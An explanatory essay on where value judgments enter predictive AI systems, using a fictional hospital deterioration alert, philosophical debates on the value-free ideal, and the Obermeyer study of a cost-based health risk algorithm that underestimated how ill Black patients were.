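# Value judgments in predictive AI systems and the limits of human approval

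## From data to decision: where a prediction is made and where a person approves it

Predictive AI systems use recorded data about a person to estimate the likelihood of an outcome that nobody can observe yet. Hospitals use them to find patients who may suddenly get worse. Courts want to know whether a defendant will offend again before they grant probation, and banks want to know whether a loan applicant will repay. *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, a paper on fairness in these systems, divides the process into a prediction step, which estimates the unknown outcome, and a decision step, which determines who gets probation or a loan. The organisations that build and buy these systems often present them as only predicting, while a person decides.

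Having a system predict and a person decide is appealing because engineers can test a prediction against what later happened, and a doctor or judge can answer for a decision. But building the system takes many choices, and people disagree about how many of them are value judgments. These are judgments about what is good, bad, fair or worth its drawbacks, and data alone cannot settle them. Following one system from raw records to action shows where these choices are made.

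### A ward alert, step by step

Patients on general hospital wards sometimes decline quickly, and some die or end up in intensive care. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* notes that abnormal vital signs often appear around 24 hours earlier and that staff sometimes miss them. Many hospitals therefore compute an early warning score for each patient and keep a rapid response team that can come to the bedside. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* describes these as separate limbs for detection and response. Some scores add up points that experts assigned to vital signs, while others come from machine learning. TechTarget reports that Epic, a records company with 42% of the US acute care market in 2024, supplies its customers with its own deterioration index.

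A fictional hospital that wants such an alert has 1,000 ward patients, of whom 100 will deteriorate. For simplicity, the system scores each patient once. The 10% base rate keeps the arithmetic easy, but it is high. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) reports deterioration in 4.6% of 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system.

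The prediction uses data from the patient record, such as age, pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and laboratory results. Missing values are also informative, because doctors tend to order some tests only for patients who already look ill. CHARTwatch, a real alert system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, therefore uses extra inputs that show whether staff took a given measurement in the last six hours and how long ago they last took it. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes that system from data extraction to bedside and is useful to read alongside the fictional example.

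No database has a column for "deterioration", so the hospital has to pick a target (also called a label), the recorded quantity that the model will learn to predict. Suppose it picks death on the ward or transfer to intensive care. This is a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one people care about. It misses patients who get much worse but recover on the ward, and it includes patients whose transfer the doctors had planned all along. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine-learning score with almost the same target, and reports that the researchers could not tell expected transfers from unexpected ones. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) summarises an ethnographic study by Passi and Barocas, which found that choosing a target takes judgment and negotiation even in ordinary commercial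 data science. For the base numbers, assume that the proxy is perfect, so the 100 patients who deteriorate are exactly the 100 with a recorded death or transfer.

Training uses data from past patients whose outcomes the hospital already knows. The model outputs a probability of deterioration for each patient, and a formula called the loss function turns the distance between that probability and the actual outcome into a penalty. The training algorithm adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty, so the loss function determines how heavily each kind of error counts. A common choice is the squared difference, with the outcome coded as 1 for a patient who deteriorated and 0 for one who did not. If the model gave 0.2 to a patient who then deteriorated, the penalty is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64; at 0.7, it would be 0.09. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) bases its whole treatment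 of prediction on defining a loss and then searching for the rule with the lowest expected loss.

The trained model gives each new patient a probability of deteriorating. Suppose a 71-year-old woman with pneumonia gets 32%. The hospital can check such predictions only across many patients, because a single patient either deteriorates or doesn't. The model is calibrated if predicted risks match how often patients deteriorate. For example, if 50 patients each get a 20% risk, about ten of them should deteriorate.

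Discrimination, unlike calibration, is how well the model ranks patients who will deteriorate above those who will not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. CHARTwatch's AUROC was 0.76 in its first 19 months of use. A model can rank patients well and still give badly wrong probabilities. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every probability from one ovarian cancer model by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, even though a woman at extreme risk would then appear to need no advanced surgery.

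Some displays do not show the probability. eCARTv5 rescales its output to a score from 0 to 100, and a reader could easily mistake a score of 93 for a 93% risk. In the retrospective test, patients deteriorated within 24 hours after about 9% of scores of 93 or more.

A probability does not yet summon anyone. For that the hospital sets a threshold, the score at or above which the system flags a patient. With a threshold of 20%, suppose the 1,000 patients divide like this:

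| | Deteriorates | Does not deteriorate | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged (risk of 20% or more) | 60 true positives | 90 false positives | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 false negatives | 810 true negatives | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a flagged patient without the outcome, and a false negative is an unflagged patient with it. Four ratios summarise the table:

- Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients whom the system flags, 60 of 100, or 60%.
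- Specificity is the share of the other patients whom it leaves alone, 810 of 900, or 90%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who do deteriorate, 60 of 150, or 40%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who stay well, 810 of 850, or about 95%.

The PPV is the share of a doctor's alerts that are correct, and it depends heavily on the base rate. If 46 patients per 1,000 deteriorate instead of 100, matching the rate at Yale New Haven, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the system produces about 28 true alerts and 95 false ones. The PPV then drops to about 22%. Real scores have similar or lower PPVs. Edelson and colleagues compared six scores at two thresholds each and found PPVs from 6.3% to 23.3%.

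Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. When Churpek and colleagues raised the eCARTv5 threshold from 93 to 97, the PPV rose from 9.0% to 14.2% and sensitivity fell from 51.8% to 38.6%. The choice of threshold depends on the cost ratio, which is how many times worse a false negative is judged to be than a false positive. Clinicians at St. Michael's wanted few false alerts and suggested two for every true one. The team picked a threshold that gave a PPV of 40% on its validation data, slightly stricter than the clinicians had suggested. In use, the PPV was about 27%, or nearly three false alerts for every true one.

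The system then presents the result to someone. Its framing is the wording, format, order and default used to present it. In the fictional hospital, a doctor's phone shows the words "HIGH RISK: consider urgent review" and two buttons, one to confirm and one to dismiss. The woman with a 32% risk gets the same message as a man with 85%. CHARTwatch likewise sorts patients into high, medium and low risk. It pages doctors about new high-risk patients, emails charge nurses a list twice a day that they use to assign more experienced nurses to sicker patients, and sends the palliative care team its own list once a day.

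The next step, human sign-off, is supposed to keep a person in charge by requiring someone to approve the system's output before it takes effect. If the doctor presses "confirm", the rapid response team goes to the bedside. If the doctor examines the woman, finds her comfortable and presses "dismiss", that is an override, a reviewer's decision to depart from the output. The doctor gets no message asking for an opinion on the 850 patients below the threshold, but can still call the team if worried about one of them.

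On real wards, staff responses to a prediction are less clear-cut than a choice between two buttons. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports a one-year trial of an alert that staff were free to ignore. The alert fired for 2,906 of 35,627 admissions, and staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of those patients (48.4%) within 24 hours. This count does not distinguish doctors who considered the alert and disagreed with it, which would be an override, from those who never looked at it. At St. Michael's, the care pathway calls for vital signs to be checked every four hours after a high-risk alert. By the hospital's measure, staff complied after 65% of alerts in the first months and 74% by the winter of 2021–22.

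### Prediction, recommendation, decision

The ward alert involves a prediction, a recommendation and a decision, which people conflate in everyday speech. "She has a 32% chance of deteriorating" is a prediction of how likely something is to happen. "Send the team to her" is a recommendation about what to do. The decision is what is actually done, and someone is answerable for it. In this case, the doctor who sent the team can be asked why.

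Official definitions are similar to these. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, define a prediction as an estimate of an unknown value from known ones and a recommendation as a suggestion for a specific action. Under the guidelines, recommendations "become decisions" once a system applies them automatically. The Commission uses "decision" only for fully automated outputs, but here the word also covers what a doctor does after reading an alert.

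A predicted probability of 32% is not enough to decide whether to send anyone. *Redeeming Data Science by Decision Modelling* (2023) argues that a choice requires both a predictive model, which gives the probability of an outcome, and a separate value model, which gives how good or bad that outcome would be. *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers* draws the ethical line in the same place, arguing that a prediction has consequences only through a policy or decision rule that ties an action to it. According to *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025), researchers have commonly chosen a prediction method first, by some measure of predictive quality and with no particular decision in mind, and set the threshold afterwards. That paper studies the two choices together, as does a smaller body of work in operations research.

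Products sometimes blur the distinction between a prediction and an instruction. "HIGH RISK" is grammatically a prediction, but on a phone that exists to summon help it works much like an instruction. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to make a similar distinction because US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), exempt software gives a health professional information and options to weigh, with enough time and explanation for an independent review. Software that gives a "specific diagnostic output or directive" is not exempt. The FDA regulates alerts for patient deterioration based on hourly pulse and oxygen readings. Urgency can matter more than grammar. The agency may choose not to enforce its requirements for software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk, but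 it still oversees the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. One of the agency's reasons is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice when it is wrong or to miss what it fails to flag, which the agency expects to increase when time is short.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that organisations may believe no automated decision-making is going on as long as a human takes the final step. According to the EDPS, however, that human is often choosing from what the system has already suggested.

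### What counts as a value judgment

Not everything that can go wrong in the chain is a matter of values. Some of it is plain factual error. The training data for CHARTwatch contained a body temperature of 700 °C, and the highest entry was 6,932 °C. Somebody mistyped, and no view about what is good or fair bears on the matter. (The repair did involve a choice. The team trimmed every measurement at the 1st and 99th percentiles, which for temperature put the upper limit at 38.3 °C, so a genuine fever of 40 °C lost its exact value too.)

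Statistical bias is a systematic gap between an estimate and the quantity it is meant to estimate. When Churpek and colleagues tested eCARTv5 on new patients, predicted and observed rates of deterioration agreed closely at low scores, but at high scores more patients deteriorated than predicted. More outcome data can reveal a gap like this, and recalibration can shrink it. In ordinary speech, "bias" also means unfairness, and a model with no statistical bias can still strike people as unfair.

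A value judgment remains even after everyone agrees on the facts. Two doctors might accept every number in the table above but want different thresholds. One wants to lower the threshold to 10% because some of the 40 missed patients may die. The other wants to keep it at 20% because more false alarms would pull nurses away from patients who need them. Data on how often an early visit prevents a death, and how many minutes a false alarm takes, would help them and might even bring them to agree. But if they still disagree about how many wasted visits are worth accepting to prevent one death, they disagree about values, because no measurement can settle that question.

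The same structure appears outside hospitals. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a research challenge that tested how well models can predict people's life outcomes. Wrongly concluding that such outcomes are hard to predict could deprive society of better-targeted policies, while wrongly concluding that they are easy to predict could harm the people those policies are supposed to help. According to the paper, weighing these risks against each other "inevitably involves value judgments".

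Calling a choice a value judgment implies that accuracy alone cannot justify it and that somebody made it, whether or not they noticed. The choice need not be arbitrary or improper, since it may rest on good arguments and have the backing of law or of nearly everyone it affects.

Which choices in this chain, from the target and the loss function to the threshold and the words on the phone, are value judgments, and which can be settled with evidence? Can the doctor with the two buttons see those judgments and change them?

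## Can a prediction be free of value judgments?

A hospital that buys the ward alert might say that the woman's 32% is only an estimate, and that values enter when somebody decides what to do about it. Philosophers have argued for more than seventy years about whether scientists can separate findings from value judgments in this way. Those who believe the separation is possible defend the "value-free ideal". *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) describes it as the view that moral, political and other non-epistemic values should not justify scientific findings. (Epistemic values, such as accuracy, concern knowledge. Patient safety is a non-epistemic value.) Both sides accept that values influence which questions scientists study and what people do with the answers, but they disagree about the steps in between.

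### The argument from inductive risk

The classic argument against the ideal comes from the philosopher Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner thought that earlier critics had relied on weak arguments. They had pointed out that scientists choose their problems and that scientists have feelings like everyone else. A defender of the ideal can answer that choosing a problem comes before the research, and that a perfect scientist would keep personal feelings out of it. Rudner wanted an argument that would apply even to the perfect scientist:

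1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgments as part of their job.

A scientist should want very strong evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but weaker evidence is enough to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers use Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk" for the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

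Statistical tests make the decision easier to see. A researcher who tests at the 5% significance level will find an effect in about one in twenty cases where there is none. A stricter level produces fewer of these false positives but misses more real effects. Rudner quotes an acknowledgment in a statistics textbook that the usual levels became standard "without any rigid theoretical justification".

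Critics have denied that scientists need to accept hypotheses at all, or that they must use ethical judgments to decide how much evidence is enough. Hardly anyone disputes that evidence falls short of certainty.

### Borderline slides

Rudner was writing about the moment when a scientist accepts a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to earlier stages of research, when scientists choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. One of her examples is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then looked for tumours in slides of the animals' livers.

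Regulators relied heavily on this study, so other experts re-examined the same slides. One did so in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and a team of seven pathologists did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. Each evaluation gave different tumour counts. The 1990 team used a new classification system that was supposed to make the categories clearer, but its members still disagreed and resorted to voting on the slides.

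Suppose a pathologist in a study of dioxin treats every borderline slide as harmless. Some tumours will go uncounted, dioxin will look safer than it is, and regulators may allow too much of it. If the pathologist instead treats every borderline slide as cancer, dioxin will look more dangerous than it is, and companies may pay for unnecessary rules. Douglas argues that pathologists who can foresee these consequences have to weigh them, because the slides do not show which mistake is worse.

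Hiding from pathologists which animals received dioxin would help keep their hopes from influencing what they see. Douglas supports this kind of blinding, but it could not fully work here because livers from the two higher doses showed visible signs of poisoning, and most of the borderline slides came from those doses.

Douglas also uses the example to argue that scientists cannot leave value judgments to whoever uses their results. A regulator who gets only a tumour count cannot tell how many slides were borderline or how the pathologists tended to classify them, and neither can an engineer who trains a model on those slides. If the pathologists usually called borderline tissue harmless, the model will learn to do so too.

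Douglas limits the role she gives to values. Wanting dioxin to be safe is no reason to believe that it is. Values matter only when scientists weigh the consequences of being wrong, and there is little to weigh if an error is extremely unlikely or would affect nothing outside the research. She gives the physics of atom beams as a possible example. A ward alert is different because it is often wrong and people act on it.

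### Report the probability and let others decide

Jeffrey gave the most influential reply to Rudner three years later, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses, but should say how probable a hypothesis is, given the evidence, and let other people decide what to do.

Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of contamination is 1%. Count a safe vaccination as +1 for either patient, an infected child as −1,000 and an infected monkey as −10. The expected value of vaccinating is then:

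- for the child, 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01, so the doctor should not use the vaccine;
- for the monkey, 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = +0.89, so the vet should.

A scientist who simply accepts that the vaccine is safe gives the doctor bad advice, and one who rejects that claim gives the vet bad advice. Always using the strictest standard does not help, because it is too strict for everyone with less at stake. But the doctor and the vet can both use the 1% figure. On the ward, a doctor deciding whether to visit and a charge nurse deciding how to assign staff could likewise use the same 32% figure and each act at a different level of risk.

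Companies describe predictive systems in much the same way. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson notes that the guide to COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, puts the score in a first step called assessment and leaves interpretation and planning to practitioners.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 1%, he wrote, has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1%. That hypothesis could also be wrong, so the scientist still has to decide whether the evidence for it is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his view that scientists only assign probabilities. He also listed others, such as the fact that physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without saying how probable they are.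 He thought such difficulties might refute his view but could not save the view that scientists accept hypotheses.

Whether Rudner's rejoinder works depends partly on what it means to have a probability. An ideal Bayesian starts with a probability for every hypothesis and updates them all by the rules of probability theory, without ever having to accept any of them. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, uses an idealised case of this kind to argue that inductive risk does not force a perfect scientist to make non-epistemic value judgments. Real scientists are not ideal Bayesians, but Johnson raises the possibility that computers could come closer.

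Reporting a probability is different from having one. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends a version of Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by distinguishing private decisions from public ones. An adviser has to express a belief in a form other people can use, and that form can lose information. If a hospital's screen offers only "low", "medium" and "high", someone has to decide how to label a 32% risk, and a wrong choice can hurt a patient.

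A model's probability also depends on choices its developers make while building it. The CHARTwatch team had to decide how to trim extreme measurements and handle missing ones before it had a model. Suppose a second team makes different but equally reasonable choices, and its model gives the woman with pneumonia 24%. Both models might be well calibrated across many patients, so outcome data might not show which number to use for her. A doctor who sees only 32% can choose when to act on it, but cannot revisit the choices that produced it. This seems a better objection to Jeffrey than Rudner's own, because it does not depend on treating every stated probability as an accepted hypothesis.

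The objection does not prove that all those earlier choices are value judgments, because a modeller can make a subjective guess about the facts without judging what is good or fair. In a similar dispute over climate models, some philosophers argue that social values influence even the estimates of uncertainty. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, reports two replies. Margaret Morrison accepts that these estimates have subjective elements but still regards making them as an epistemic task, and Wendy Parker thinks the argument exaggerates how much social values matter.

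### Hedging, and the difference between believing and acting

If two reasonable models give 24% and 32%, the hospital could report both. Similarly, the pathologists could have reported a range of tumour counts instead of voting. Betz defends the value-free ideal along these lines. He argues that scientists can avoid value-laden decisions by being open about uncertainty and hedging their claims until what remains is beyond reasonable doubt. His example of good practice is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research and states how uncertain its findings are.

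Hedging helps, since a range shows uncertainty that a single number leaves out. But someone still has to decide when a doubt stops being reasonable. Criminal courts demand proof beyond reasonable doubt largely because people think that convicting an innocent person is especially bad, so the standard reflects a value judgment. Betz could answer that some claims are so safe that everyone would accept them, however bad they think an error would be. "Her risk is somewhere between 2% and 80%" may be such a claim, but it does not help a doctor who wants to visit patients with a risk above 20%. A narrower range would be more useful but also more likely to be wrong, so whoever chooses it faces inductive risk again.

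One response to Betz, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, argues that even the IPCC has to "translate" its claims. Other critics worry that policymakers will ignore advice with too many qualifications. Betz points out that these critics offer no detailed evidence for this.

The philosopher Isaac Levi objected to a different part of Rudner's argument, the claim that ethics determines how much evidence is enough. He distinguished deciding what to believe from deciding how to act. Someone deciding whether to vaccinate a child has to consider harm, but someone who only wants to know the truth can use purely epistemic standards, such as weighing the risk of error against how informative the conclusion would be. Audi (1982) examines this critique in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* as part of a wider discussion of Rudner.

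Levi's distinction is plausible for much of basic science. A researcher could come to believe that a fast pulse often precedes deterioration without planning to act on that belief. The distinction is much less useful to the hospital, which wants a prediction only so that staff can act on it.

### Applying the arguments to machine learning

Justin Biddle identified value-laden choices throughout the development of systems that predict reoffending. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* lists the stages Biddle found: framing the problem, choosing data, balancing accuracy against explainability, choosing a conception of fairness, choosing the form of the output, and deciding how much to disclose. A defender of value-free prediction could concede that most of these involve value judgments and still claim that the learning itself is neutral.

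Karaca argues that values can also enter during training. In one example, a bank trains a model on past customers to accept or reject new loan applicants. The bank loses business if the model rejects a reliable applicant and loses money if it accepts an unreliable one. The modellers assign a cost to each kind of mistake before training, and the training algorithm then searches for the model with the lowest total cost. A cautious bank and a bank that wants to grow would assign different costs and so get different models from the same data.

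Jeffrey's reply does not work for this model, because it outputs only "accept" or "reject". A loan officer who disagrees with the costs the bank assigned to errors has no probability to which they can apply their own. The reply works better for a model that gives probabilities and was trained without such costs.

Karaca does think that checking a model's predictions against the outcomes in the test data is purely epistemic. This seems right, because whether a patient went to intensive care is a matter of fact, even if choosing that outcome as the target took judgment. Karaca also regards the choice of performance measure as purely epistemic, which is harder to accept. In the table for the fictional hospital, the alert classifies 87% of the 1,000 patients correctly, while a model that never flags anyone would classify 90% correctly. Karaca rejects plain accuracy in such cases because it treats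 the two kinds of error as equally bad, but deciding that one error is worse than the other is already a value judgment.

Johnson's argument is broader and starts from underdetermination, the fact that any finite set of data fits many different patterns. The records of 1,000 past patients fit countless rules that make different predictions about the next patient, so a learning algorithm needs further assumptions to choose between them. Under the value-free ideal, those assumptions can reflect only epistemic values, such as a preference for simple rules. Drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, Johnson argues that nobody can cleanly separate epistemic values from social ones.

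One of Johnson's examples is the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. Twenty years later, it turned out that women had been taking nearly twice as much as they should, and many still had enough in their bodies the next morning to make driving dangerous. According to Johnson, the researchers had treated the male body as the standard case, which kept their theory simple but carried over a social assumption about whose bodies count as normal. A defender of the ideal could reply that the research was bad by epistemic standards alone, since better data on women would have exposed the mistake. The example shows that a preference for simplicity can conceal a social assumption, but it does not show that every such preference does.

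Sterkenburg thinks some arguments move too quickly from underdetermination to values. Data alone cannot settle which rule to choose, but beliefs about the facts can supply what is missing. Suppose a chemist finds that a few samples of a salt form crystals of a certain shape. If the chemist already believes that each crystalline substance has one characteristic shape, it is reasonable to expect the same shape from the next sample. That belief is about crystals and involves no judgment about what is good or fair.

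Sterkenburg makes the same point about Ravit Dotan's mathematical version of the argument. The "no-free-lunch" theorems prove, roughly, that every learning algorithm performs badly in some possible situations. Dotan concludes that we cannot choose between algorithms by their accuracy, so non-epistemic values have to play a part in the choice. Sterkenburg replies that designers can choose assumptions they think are true of their actual situation. When Yann LeCun and colleagues built a neural network to read handwritten digits in 1989, they assumed that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image was probably worth detecting elsewhere too. They had an epistemic reason for this assumption, because they wanted the network to read new digits correctly.

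But Sterkenburg does not claim that machine learning is value-free. LeCun's team also had to choose starting values for the network's parameters and a loss function that the training method could handle. Convenience influenced these choices, and no evidence showed that they were the only right ones. The training images came from mail passing through the post office in Buffalo, New York, and the network sometimes failed on handwriting styles missing from them. Sterkenburg doubts that anyone can fully separate the design of a learning algorithm from earlier choices about what problem it should solve. He also largely sets aside the argument from inductive risk, noting that philosophers generally consider it the strongest one.

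Sterkenburg does not settle whether convenience counts as a value in the relevant sense. The answer probably depends on the case. A team that stops improving a model because more computing would be too expensive has judged what extra accuracy is worth, but one that uses the usual random starting values may not have judged anything.

Elliott's *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal* surveys the main arguments and concludes that the ideal is very hard to maintain in its traditional form, though someone might be able to defend a different version. For predictive systems, a modest version looks defensible. People can check predictions against recorded outcomes without making value judgments, and they can often give factual reasons for a modelling choice. However, this does not show that the prediction itself is neutral.

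### Values that nobody present chose

Often nobody consciously weighs the consequences of error, although Rudner's argument makes it sound as if someone does each time. For example, a nurse reads a number off a sealed instrument, or a doctor reads 32% on a phone. Even researchers, as Douglas notes, usually take their significance level from their field's tradition or their statistical software.

In these apparent counterexamples, people accept claims without making a value judgment themselves, but someone else may have made one earlier. The manufacturer of the instrument decided how much error to tolerate, and the researchers who established a convention decided which mistakes to guard against. The values in a prediction can therefore belong to an institution, or to people who left it years ago. This makes inductive risk partly political and historical, since an honest and careful doctor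 can still pass on a judgment that nobody at the hospital would make today.

Rudner thought that scientists become more objective by stating exactly which value judgments their work involves, and that ignoring these judgments leaves part of the scientific method "out of control". A hospital could likewise record who made each choice and why.

### An AI that only estimates probabilities

Jeffrey's idea has a modern counterpart in AI safety. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", a system with no goals of its own. It would generate theories that might explain the data, and it would answer questions with probabilities. Bengio also launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to work on the idea. One proposed use is to guard against harm by AI agents, which are systems that act on their own. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability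 that the action would cause harm, and a separate rule would block it if the probability was too high.

A system with no goals would have no motive to shade its answers, but its predictions about harm would still depend on what counts as harm. Someone can check whether a patient died within 30 days. To check whether an action caused harm, they must first decide whether harm includes a lost job, a small breach of privacy, or an injury to one person that prevents injuries to ten others. The developers could write a definition or have the system learn one from examples labelled by people, who would face borderline cases much as the pathologists did.

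Someone also has to choose the highest acceptable probability of harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of serious harm may be acceptable for an emergency operation and far too high for a software update. A single limit for every action would be the same for the child and the monkey, which is the mistake Jeffrey wanted scientists to avoid. Separate limits would avoid this mistake, but the developers, the agent's users or a regulator would have to decide how much risk to accept for each kind of action.

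## Choosing what to predict

Anyone estimating the chance of harm must first define harm. Developers of ordinary predictive systems face the same problem at the start of every project. A hospital wants to help its sickest patients and an employer wants to hire good people, but a training algorithm needs a table column with a value for every past case. Researchers call the step from the goal to the column "problem formulation". According to *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), the main decisions in this step are what to predict, which inputs to use and which people the model will cover.

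### How a goal becomes a column

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes this happening inside a company. One of the two researchers spent six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce firm. A subsidiary of the firm, which the paper calls CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted car loans and sold these "leads" to car dealers. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

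CarCorp had no column for quality, so the staff replaced it step by step with something they could predict:

1. They agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, which meant someone the dealer would be willing to finance.
2. Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had financed, so the team turned to credit scores, which strongly influence dealers' decisions.
3. CarCorp had credit scores for only about 10% of its leads, and only as ranges that overlapped, such as 476–525 and 451–500. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the team tried to predict whether each person's score was above 500.

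The models did little better than chance, and the company eventually halted the project. Had they worked, the two versions would have affected borrowers differently. Predicting dealers' decisions would have sent most people to the dealer most likely to accept them, but it would also have copied any prejudice in those dealers' past decisions. Predicting credit scores would have shut out people with scores below 500, including any whom a dealer would have financed, but it might have introduced dealers to customers they used to overlook. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is clearly better. They also report that nobody on the project explicitly debated its ethics, and that the staff chose a version based on what data they had and what more data would cost.

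### Predicting cost to find the sickest patients

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial system that chose patients for "high-risk care management" programs, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programs are expensive, so hospitals want to enrol the patients who will benefit most, and they assume those are the patients with the greatest need. By industry estimates, systems of this type scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

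The system used a year of insurance records, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. It predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year. At the hospital in the study, the system automatically identified patients for the program if they were above the 97th percentile of risk. For patients above the 55th percentile, it prompted their primary care doctors to consider enrolling them.

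The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The score predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. The researchers then compared the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

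Both results can be true because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. All the patients had insurance, but the researchers point to other obstacles, such as transport, child care, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. A model that predicted these costs correctly would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

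To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile:

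| Target | Black patients in this group | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but did not bring it close to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation that used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which cannot be known in advance, so it is better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast of what a new target would achieve.

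The table also shows why someone might choose cost on purpose, since the cost model found more of the future spending than the illness model, which found more of the illness. Reducing spending was one of the program's aims, so Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice reasonable. That choice is much harder to defend in a hospital that says it is looking for its sickest patients.

Doctors made the final choice for most of the patients the system referred, and they could see information from each patient's records. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking the same number of patients at random from each score level would have made the share 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.83). Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised it to 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected who could enrol, so these figures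 do not isolate the effect of the doctors' judgment. Still, human review did far less to correct for the choice of target than changing the target would have done.

### What happened after the study

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to develop this into a better system.

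Within days, New York's health and financial regulators told UnitedHealth Group to show that the system, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it, in a letter quoted in Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. UnitedHealth defended the product, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

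Researchers have since used the case to look for ways to catch such problems earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests AEquity, a method that compares possible targets before anyone builds a full model. The researchers tested whether it could identify cost as the biased target and help select a fairer one, using data from 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data. They concluded that it could do this with small samples.

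*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same program to examine how the choice of inputs can matter when the target is biased. In a hypothetical example, a model that predicts cost also receives each patient's distance from the nearest clinic. Patients who live far away get less care, so this input makes the cost predictions more accurate, but it also lowers those patients' scores even when they are just as ill as other patients.

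### Testing whether a proxy fits

Social scientists have long had to measure constructs, which are things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or political ideology. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that developers of predictive systems should borrow social scientists' methods for checking whether a measurement captures its construct.

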